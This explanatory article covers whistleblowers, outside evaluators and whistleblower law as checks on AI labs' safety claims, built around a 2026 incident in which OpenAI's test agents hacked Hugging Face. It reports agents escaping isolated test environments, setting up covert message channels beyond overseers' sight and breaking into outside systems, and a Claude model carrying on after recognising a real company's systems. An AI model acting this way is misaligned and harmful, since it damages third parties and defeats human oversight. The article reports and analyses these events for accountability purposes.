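# Whistleblowers and outside experts as public judges of AI labs' safety practices

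## Who judges the labs from outside, and the incident that brought them to attention

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Most of what the public knows about safety inside these companies comes from the companies themselves. Two groups check or contradict that account. Insiders, who are present and former employees and contractors, sometimes disclose what they saw at work. Outside experts test a lab's models, investigate its conduct, or assess it from public information. Both groups' work drew wide attention in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

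### What the labs know and outsiders do not

An AI lab holds its models, the records of what they did and the results of the tests it ran on them. It publishes some of this, mainly in two kinds of document. It reports the safety tests of a model it releases in a system card, and it sets out in a safety framework which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The lab picks most of the tests and decides how much of the results to publish, and outside readers can seldom check what it publishes against its records.

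A lab can also report only what it has noticed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. (An incident here means an event in which a model or a safeguard fails in a way that harms, or could have harmed, people or systems.) The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that helped run the tests had known that the models could reach the internet, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. If Anthropic had not searched its records, or had kept quiet about what it found, probably no one else would have told the public.

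Legal powers only partly close the gap. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other episodes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such events, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the figure of more than 80 is also higher than the number outside researchers had found.

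The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. No court has tested the state's allegations, and OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the technical report OpenAI had published, the independent report it had commissioned and the organisations it had notified. The public count could still be incomplete even if all of this is true.

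Officials who work from second-hand accounts also make mistakes. When 15 states together pressed OpenAI for answers, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* described the company as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was a research prototype it never meant to release.

### Whistleblowers, evaluators and commentators

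A whistleblower is an insider who discloses conduct they believe wrongful or dangerous to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowers can see internal messages, ignored alarms and the arguments that preceded a decision, which outsiders cannot, but each sees only part of the company. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one team at the company observed agents exchanging messages through a channel they were not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the exchanges meant. Honest employees from the two groups, speaking to a reporter that week, would have given different accounts of the company.

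The lab pays the whistleblower, often partly in shares, so it can make disclosure expensive. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or any other harm done to a person because they disclosed something. According to NPR, California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

Whistleblowers supply facts that outsiders lacked, but some insiders who speak in public offer opinions instead. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that on 28 July more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published a letter suggesting that society might need the option to "buy time" to deal with emerging risks. The letter is a collective opinion that carries weight because of who signed it.

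A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or examines its practices, usually with access granted by the lab. One such evaluator, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their investigators were the only people outside OpenAI who could read the agents' chain of thought in bulk. Chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. But the lab decides how much evaluators can examine. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

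Evaluators differ in who pays them. METR relies on donations. Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's three incidents, is a commercial company whose test environments labs use, so it was partly examining its own work when it joined Anthropic's review. Access also limits evaluators' independence, since even one that takes no money from a lab needs the lab's consent to come back.

Outside commentators publicly assess a lab from published or leaked material, without access granted by the lab. They include academics, journalists, independent researchers and executives of other technology companies. Because they have no access to lose, they can be blunt. They mostly risk their reputations, if they guess wrong about things they cannot see. Their employers pay them, and some of those employers have interests of their own. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*,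 described growing calls for disclosure three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. An executive at another AI company may have both a legitimate and a commercial reason to demand disclosure.

People without access can still find new facts, because agents that reach the open internet leave traces there. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without authorisation.

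One person can move between these roles. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, and he now publishes forecasts and criticism through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he leads. He is a witness to what happened at OpenAI before he left, but he comments on the Hugging Face attack using the same documents as everybody else.

### The Hugging Face incident

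Nearly everything known about the weeks before the attack comes from what OpenAI published afterwards. In May and June the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared part of the company's systems. The practice spread until the agents had an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. On 4 July the agents' activity grew heavy enough to knock out an internal service. OpenAI's security team repaired the service, and the repair happened to wipe the message board. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

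One of those tests was ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. By 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks had re-established the message board and regained access to the internet. Over the next few days they turned to outside services, and between 11 and 13 July hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The public did not know about any of these events at the time.

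On 16 July, Hugging Face, the victim, became the first to disclose the incident publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and had told the police. It did not know which model was behind the attack. To reconstruct events, it had analysed a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, using an openly available model on its own machines because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Hugging Face could reveal the breach without a whistleblower or an evaluator because, unlike most outsiders, it had its own logs.

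The next day, Forlini reports, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had hacked the startup. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their maximum capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hack "a significant security incident" on social media (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

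How OpenAI found out is still in dispute. The company says an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and that they made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. The California Attorney General writes in a complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI traced the attack to itself after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly on 16 July, so the disclosure did not depend on OpenAI.

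In late July, Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Lau and colleagues date it to 27 July and Fortune to 29 July; the earlier date fits better, since OpenAI linked to the document in an update on 28 July. Adrien Carreira, one of its contributors, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In its 28 July update, OpenAI said that the "pre-release" model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, and disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The next day, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. Reuters reported separately that the agents had compromised a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

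**5 August.** OpenAI staff described the message board in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and traced its beginnings to May.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside investigators released their own 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The most damaging new facts came from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signs that the company had missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In July it had told the public that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", but it now emerged that in late May one of its teams had seen agents get onto the internet. An insider on the right team could have caught the contradiction in July,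 when outside commentators had no means of doing so.

The explanation of the attack changed too. OpenAI first said the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In its August account, OpenAI gives weight to both explanations and adds that the attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not use the scoring rule they were trying to satisfy. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and that its report contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's.

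More information came out in the autumn, as two US senators opened inquiries. California's complaint lists alleged incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

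### Breaches at other labs

Anthropic and Meta have since acknowledged that their agents broke into outside systems, as Reuters reported in September. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, found all three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. It argued that they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines online while Claude was told in its instructions that they were offline. The argument has some force for two of the incidents but is weaker for the one involving Claude Opus 4.7, which by Anthropic's own account recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. Anthropic was also judging its own conduct, though it said it was in talks with METR about an outside review.

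OpenAI's spokesperson has described the problem as "identified by every major AI lab". A broader count by METR gives this some support. METR has collected 44 cases, across the big developers, of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from a test or fabricating what they reported, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

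## Deciding whether a concern justifies disclosure

An employee of an AI lab who notices something troubling has to decide whether anyone ought to disclose it, and whether they have the duty to do so themselves. Management researchers and philosophers have studied both questions for decades, mostly using cases from manufacturing, aerospace and government. Their answers apply fairly well to AI labs when the concern is about something that has happened, but less well when it is about something that might happen.

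### What counts as whistleblowing

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli define whistleblowing as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to act on them. The definition covers anonymous reports and reports by people whose job is to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors. Scholars disagreed at the time about whether internal complaints count. Near and Miceli included them, partly because nobody had yet studied how much internal and external reports differ.

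The word "illegitimate" in Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing is the important one for AI labs. They take the concept from the sociologist Max Weber, and consider a practice legitimate if the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once made employees buy the firm's products, and this stopped being legitimate when employees refused to accept the rule. An employee can therefore blow the whistle on conduct that breaks no law. Hersh (2023), in *Whistleblowers*, finds that most definitions allow for this, although no single definition is agreed on.

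The definition excludes anyone who was never part of the organisation and anyone with the authority to stop the practice themselves. It also excludes employees who simply dislike a decision that was the managers' to make. This last exclusion is hard to apply, because the employee and the managers may disagree about whose decision it was.

Near and Miceli set no standard of evidence or motive, so a mistaken or spiteful employee can still be a whistleblower. Other definitions are stricter. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* requires the person to justifiably believe that the wrongdoing is serious and to intend to stop it. According to the Government Accountability Project's *What is a Whistleblower?*, a common legal definition depends on what the person "reasonably believes".

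The broad definition suits Near and Miceli's aim of explaining who reports and what happens next. In their model, the employee decides whether the practice is wrong and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to stop it and whether to punish the employee. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents put the chance of achieving something among their two most important motives, and about 40% chose protection from retaliation. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) analysed questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that people who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and their evidence was convincing. This research describes how employees decide, but philosophers who tried to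 answer how they ought to decide picked out much the same considerations.

### When disclosure becomes a duty

The business ethicist Richard De George offered a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations who are thinking of going public about the safety of a product. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. De George permits an employee to go public if:

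1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employee has told their superiors about the concern;
3. the employee got no satisfaction from them and has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

He thinks the employee has a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and that the company's policy is wrong;
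5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The list is based on the idea, also described in Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle*, that people should prevent serious harm to others when they can do so without sacrificing much themselves. Whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal, which may be why De George asks for so much before he calls whistleblowing a duty. He later relaxed the last condition. In the 1990 version, as the teaching page *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)* gives it, the employee needs only "a reasonable chance of success". This change matters because hardly anyone can prove in advance that a newspaper story will change a company's behaviour.

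In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) argued that the standard theory has the wrong starting point and that its exceptions are numerous enough to "swamp the rule". Whistleblowers usually bear heavy burdens, some reveal wrongs that do no obvious harm, and many fail to prevent anything. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster, when it was too late to save the crew.

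Davis instead derives the duty from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted by Oxford University Press). Whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal. An employee whose work contributes to a wrong takes part in it by staying silent, even if speaking up would not prevent any harm. In *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) has since developed a similar duty for civil servants.

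Defenders of the older view reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases. Boisjoly's testimony, for example, could still help prevent a second accident. *Ethics and the organizational person*, a later article in De George's defence, concedes a serious logical problem in his argument but keeps its spirit, including the acceptance that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions will settle every case. De George's list therefore seems best used as a set of things to check.

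### Facts, judgements and forecasts

De George had in mind products whose faults show up in test results and accident reports. An insider at an AI lab may have that sort of evidence or something much less definite.

A specific fact is the simplest thing to disclose, such as a lab's failure to run a safety test it had promised. Other people can check this against a log or an email, even if they don't share the insider's opinions about AI. De George's demand for documents fits such cases well. One dated record of agents reaching the internet in May would have been enough to contradict OpenAI's July claim about its isolated tests.

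An insider may instead want to disclose a judgement of the company's practices, such as "managers here ignore safety warnings". Documents can support this, but it takes more of them, because one ignored warning doesn't show a pattern. To convince an impartial observer, the insider would need to show how often managers had acted on warnings, and perhaps how other labs behave, but few employees see enough of a company to know.

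Some insiders worry most about the future, and may believe that nobody will be able to control a model the lab plans to build next year. They can document the test results behind this forecast but not the forecast itself, and reasonable people will disagree about what those results imply. De George's evidence condition is therefore a poor fit for forecasts. Even a well-reasoned warning about an unprecedented danger would nearly always fail it until the danger arrived. His publicity condition is even harder to meet, because the insider would have to show that a news story will prevent a harm whose date and form nobody knows.

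When Boisjoly tried to stop the Challenger launch, his concern was a forecast. Afterwards he could testify that his company had ignored problems with the rockets. A rule that recognised only testimony about facts would not have recognised his concern until after the launch.

The evidence condition should stay, because without it every worried employee could claim a duty to publish confidential material. But De George requires documents only for a duty to speak, so an insider with a well-reasoned forecast may still have permission to do so. They can also disclose the facts behind the forecast as facts and offer the forecast itself as an opinion. Often a forecast can be shared without disclosing secrets. The employees who signed the "buy time" letter, for example, could make their case without revealing any internal documents.

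### An engineer and an unmonitored test

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI lab helps run a test in which agents try to break into practice systems. Software normally monitors the agents and alerts staff if the agents stray outside the test. One night, the engineer notices during a run that the monitoring is off and warns the two managers in charge. They reply that restarting would delay the test by a day, and they let the run finish. Nobody finds any damage, and the managers have not clearly broken a law.

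Under Near and Miceli's definition, reporting this would be whistleblowing if the managers' decision was immoral or illegitimate. That depends largely on what the lab had promised. If its safety framework says staff will monitor all such tests, the managers broke the company's own rule. If the framework leaves monitoring to the managers' discretion, the engineer may just disagree with a decision the managers were entitled to make. So the engineer should read the framework before doing anything else.

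De George would next ask about harm. A test without monitoring doesn't injure anyone by itself, so the engineer needs to know whether the agents could have reached real systems and whether the lab plans to run more tests in the same way. The attack on Hugging Face makes the danger plausible, but it still has to be shown for this test. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States considered a similar case, in which an engineer complained of unsatisfactory plans and wasted public money. The society's code required engineers to notify the authorities when a design endangered public health and welfare, which was "not quite the case before us". The board nevertheless thought that dismissing the complaint on that ground would be too narrow.

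The engineer has told the managers, as De George requires, but has not gone above them, so De George would not yet permit public disclosure. The engineer should write to whoever oversees safety at the lab and then, if nothing happens, to the board. If the board does nothing and the unmonitored tests continue and pose a serious danger, the engineer is permitted to go public. Whether the engineer also has a duty to do so depends on the evidence. The log and the managers' reply would convince most people that the monitoring was off and that the managers knew. De George also asks for proof that the company's policy was wrong, which is a judgement, and the managers may have reasons the engineer has not heard. The engineer also has to consider whether publicity would make the lab monitor its tests. There may be a reasonable chance of that, which is what the 1990 version requires, but the engineer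 probably can't get the strong evidence required by the original wording.

Davis would look at the engineer's own part, which was to run the test. If the lab later reports the results in a system card as the product of a careful process, the engineer's work will have helped to mislead readers. Davis would count that as a reason to speak even though nobody was hurt and even if speaking changes nothing, provided that the managers' conduct was a serious wrong. Deciding whether it was is no easier under his theory than under De George's. An internal report that led the lab to correct the record and restore the monitoring would also end the engineer's part in the wrong, so under both theories the engineer's next step is to report internally, though the theories diverge if the board refuses to act.

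Complicity explains well why this engineer should speak. It works less well for a colleague on another team who reads the same log but took no part in the test. On Davis's reasoning, that colleague has little or no duty to speak, despite having equally good evidence. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* describes an older analysis by Simon, Powers and Gunnemann that covers the colleague's case. They base a duty to help partly on how critical the need is and partly on proximity, by which they largely mean having notice of the danger, as the colleague does.

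### Objections to disclosure

The engineer has reasons to be loyal to the lab that pays them and the colleagues who rely on them. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* accepts that going public is a breach of loyalty, but weighs this against the duty not to harm the people a company serves. Colleagues also have a good claim to fair treatment, which the engineer can meet by telling them before going public and keeping junior staff's names out of the report. Loyalty to colleagues is a weak reason to hide a danger from outsiders who never agreed to take the risk.

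Confidentiality is a more serious matter, because labs have secrets that they ought to keep, including customers' data and the files that make up their models. Bellaby (2017), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, discusses the same tension in intelligence agencies, which need some secrecy to succeed but have used too much of it to hide abuses. A lab's secrecy also protects its profits, so its claim to silence is often weaker than a spy agency's. A promise of confidentiality can reasonably cover how the lab trains its agents. It is harder to see why it should cover the fact that nobody was watching them. (Whether a court would agree is a legal question, and the engineer should get advice on it before disclosing anything.)

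A detailed disclosure could itself cause harm. If the engineer explains exactly how an agent could get out of the test environment, someone else may use the method. The public usually does not need to know it. "The monitoring was off overnight and the managers knew" is enough for an official to start asking questions, and it would not help an attacker. But a claim without technical detail is harder to check. If the concern is the flaw itself, the engineer should give the details only to people who can repair or verify it.

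The engineer may also be wrong. Perhaps a second monitoring system was running, or the machines were not connected to the internet. Near and Miceli note that managers sometimes reach a different view because they have information the employee lacks. In a commentary on a teaching case, Davis considers an employee with a well-grounded suspicion that a colleague may be breaking environmental rules. He concludes that the employee has done enough by alerting superiors, because the employee does not know that the public is in danger. This suggests that a wider audience requires stronger evidence. A reasonable suspicion justifies a question to a manager, because a mistake at that stage does little harm. A public accusation can damage people who did nothing wrong, so the engineer should have the documents before making one.

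Finally, a friend might tell the engineer to keep quiet and stay, because people inside the company can achieve more. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice. The friend's advice has some merit, because an engineer who stays can switch the monitoring back on next time, and the lab may replace one who leaves with somebody less careful.

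But staying helps only if the engineer speaks up and somebody listens, and these managers have already ignored one warning. Near and Miceli cite research in which people's willingness to complain again depended closely on whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed, and not on whether they had suffered retaliation. The engineer could also speak out after leaving, since Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing includes former employees. Davis's view gives the engineer a moral reason to leave, because staying means contributing to the next unmonitored test. The hope of future influence can become an indefinite excuse for silence, so an engineer who stays for that reason should decide now what change they expect to see, and by what date.

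### What the engineer should write down

The engineer should start a record on the day of the test, while memory is fresh. It should include the name of the run, the hours when monitoring was off, the wording of the warning, who received it, and what they replied. It should also cover which systems the agents could reach, what the safety framework requires, and each later attempt to raise the matter inside the company. The engineer should separate what they saw from what others told them, and list what they do not know, such as whether a second monitor was running. If the managers gave a reason for continuing, the engineer should record it in the managers' own words. The engineer should ask a lawyer which documents they may copy or keep.

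Stephen Unger, an engineer who wrote about professional ethics, advises potential whistleblowers to check and recheck their work, talk to the other side, and back off if their case proves weak. He also warns them never to exaggerate, because "if you make one little mistake, they'll focus on that to discredit you", as he told an interviewer in an article hosted by the Online Ethics Center. An engineer recording a concern should therefore leave out guesses about managers' motives, rumours from other teams and any number they cannot support. They should also leave out passwords, customers' data, working attack methods and unrelated trade secrets. "Monitoring was off from 22:10 to 07:05; I told both managers at 22:40; the run continued" is a useful entry, but "Management doesn't care about safety" is not, even if the engineer has come to believe it. Any forecast about where such habits will lead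 should go in a separate document, signed or anonymous, so that anyone who rejects the forecast can still check the times.

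## Contracts and laws that restrain or protect an insider

The engineer who noticed the unmonitored test could lose a job, a large sum of money or a lawsuit for reporting it, even with a good moral case for doing so. The risk depends on the contracts the engineer has signed and on whether any law protects a person in that job who makes that report to that recipient. The public learned how restrictive a lab's contracts could be in May 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreements leaked.

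### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company, even truthfully. The promise lasted for life, and signers could not reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity.

Much of what labs pay is equity, a stake in the company's value that vests once the employee has worked there long enough. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of a bill before the US Congress, cites self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Equity in a private company is hard to sell. OpenAI's staff could usually cash theirs out only at sales the company arranged, and documents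 Vox published later in May showed that the company could exclude people from them.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He has said that this was about 85% of his family's wealth.

Sam Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and that it should never have been in the company's documents. Vox then published company documents he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless the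 obligation was mutual.

OpenAI withdrew the non-disparagement clause under pressure from the press, without an order from a court or regulator. Its employees still had their ordinary duty to keep company information confidential. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but could still be sued for publishing an internal document that showed it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

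On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
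3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had conceded much of the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth is the most demanding, because it would let an employee make confidential material public. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one.

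In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. A company can break the rule by using a contract that discourages such reports, even if it never enforces the contract. The insiders alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees give up the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit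 process.

The SEC enforces the rule. Sayidali and colleagues report that the agency brought a record number of cases under it in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not help an employee who wants to tell another agency or a newspaper that a model is dangerous.

### Dangers that break no law

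The letter's signatories also complained, in a passage the Institute for Law & AI quotes, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Congress has usually protected workers one industry at a time, often after a scandal, and private-sector employees are generally protected only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law, but it applies to government employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the escape of the company's agents and warned a government body.

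Several laws and one pending bill now bear on such a case. The table shows their provisions as of December 2026. Its last column covers only disclosure to the press. An employee may still have a contractual or constitutional argument that these statutes do not provide.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies | Press disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | Civil action, injunction, legal fees | No |
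| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of any law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty, punitive damages for wilful conduct | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act (as amended from January 2025) | Employees | A breach of state or federal law; a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A supervisor, officer or board member, or a government body | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, damages, a civil penalty | No |
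| EU Whistleblower Directive (applied to the AI Act since August 2026) | Workers past, present and prospective, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and trainees | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | An internal channel or a public authority | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Yes, on conditions |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of companies with publicly traded shares, of their consolidated subsidiaries and of their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, some other frauds, and breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages | No |
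| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and independent contractors, past and present | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages | No |

### California

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the only one of these laws in force that was written for AI labs. Its definition of a "covered employee" is narrow. It includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors. The statute defines critical safety incidents as certain grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

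The danger an employee reports must also be very large. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of several forms, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

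Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 for this threshold, but they do not mention that a covered employee may also report a breach of SB 53 itself, however small the danger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a covered employee may report a large developer that ignores its own framework.

The engineer's position therefore again depends on the framework. Running tests of whether agents can break into computer systems probably counts as assessing the relevant risk, though the lab might argue that the engineer only maintains the machines. It would be hard to show that one night without monitoring, with no damage found, endangered more than 50 lives. But if the framework promises monitoring, the engineer can report a breach of SB 53 without proving any danger. If it leaves monitoring to the managers' discretion, the engineer has a weak claim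 to protection.

The engineer may take the report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

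If the lab then dismissed the engineer, the engineer would have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The lab would then have to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate reasons. The engineer could also ask a court for an injunction while the case continued.

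The colleague who read the log but works on another team is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. An older provision, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a manager. Because SB 53 makes it unlawful to break the framework, section 1102.5 also protects the colleague for reporting a suspected breach of it. It does not protect an employee who reports a danger that is lawful.

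### New York and Illinois

The general employment laws of New York and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers that break no law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who reports a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee does not need a safety job, and the danger does not need to threaten 50 lives. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is now an exception too, because it amended its Whistleblower Act, effective 2025, to cover dangers as well.

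An engineer at a lab's New York office would therefore have a better argument than one in San Francisco if the framework made no promise about monitoring. The New York engineer would need grounds to believe that the agents could have reached real systems. New York law also calls for an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. The engineer has already done this by warning the managers. The result would be similar in Illinois, where the statute names board members among the people who may receive a report.

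Both states have also passed safety laws for frontier developers, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A breach of either law gives employees something further to report. Congress may replace these rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal that would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control but keep state consumer and civil rights laws that apply to everybody. General employment statutes like New York's look safer under this proposal than the whistleblower provisions of SB 53. The proposal may become milder. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its two sponsors was reworking it to override only less strict state laws.

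### The European Union

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member state has its own law to carry it out. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to breaches of that act. The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53, including job applicants, shareholders, unpaid trainees and people who work for a lab's contractors. It protects people who help a colleague report.

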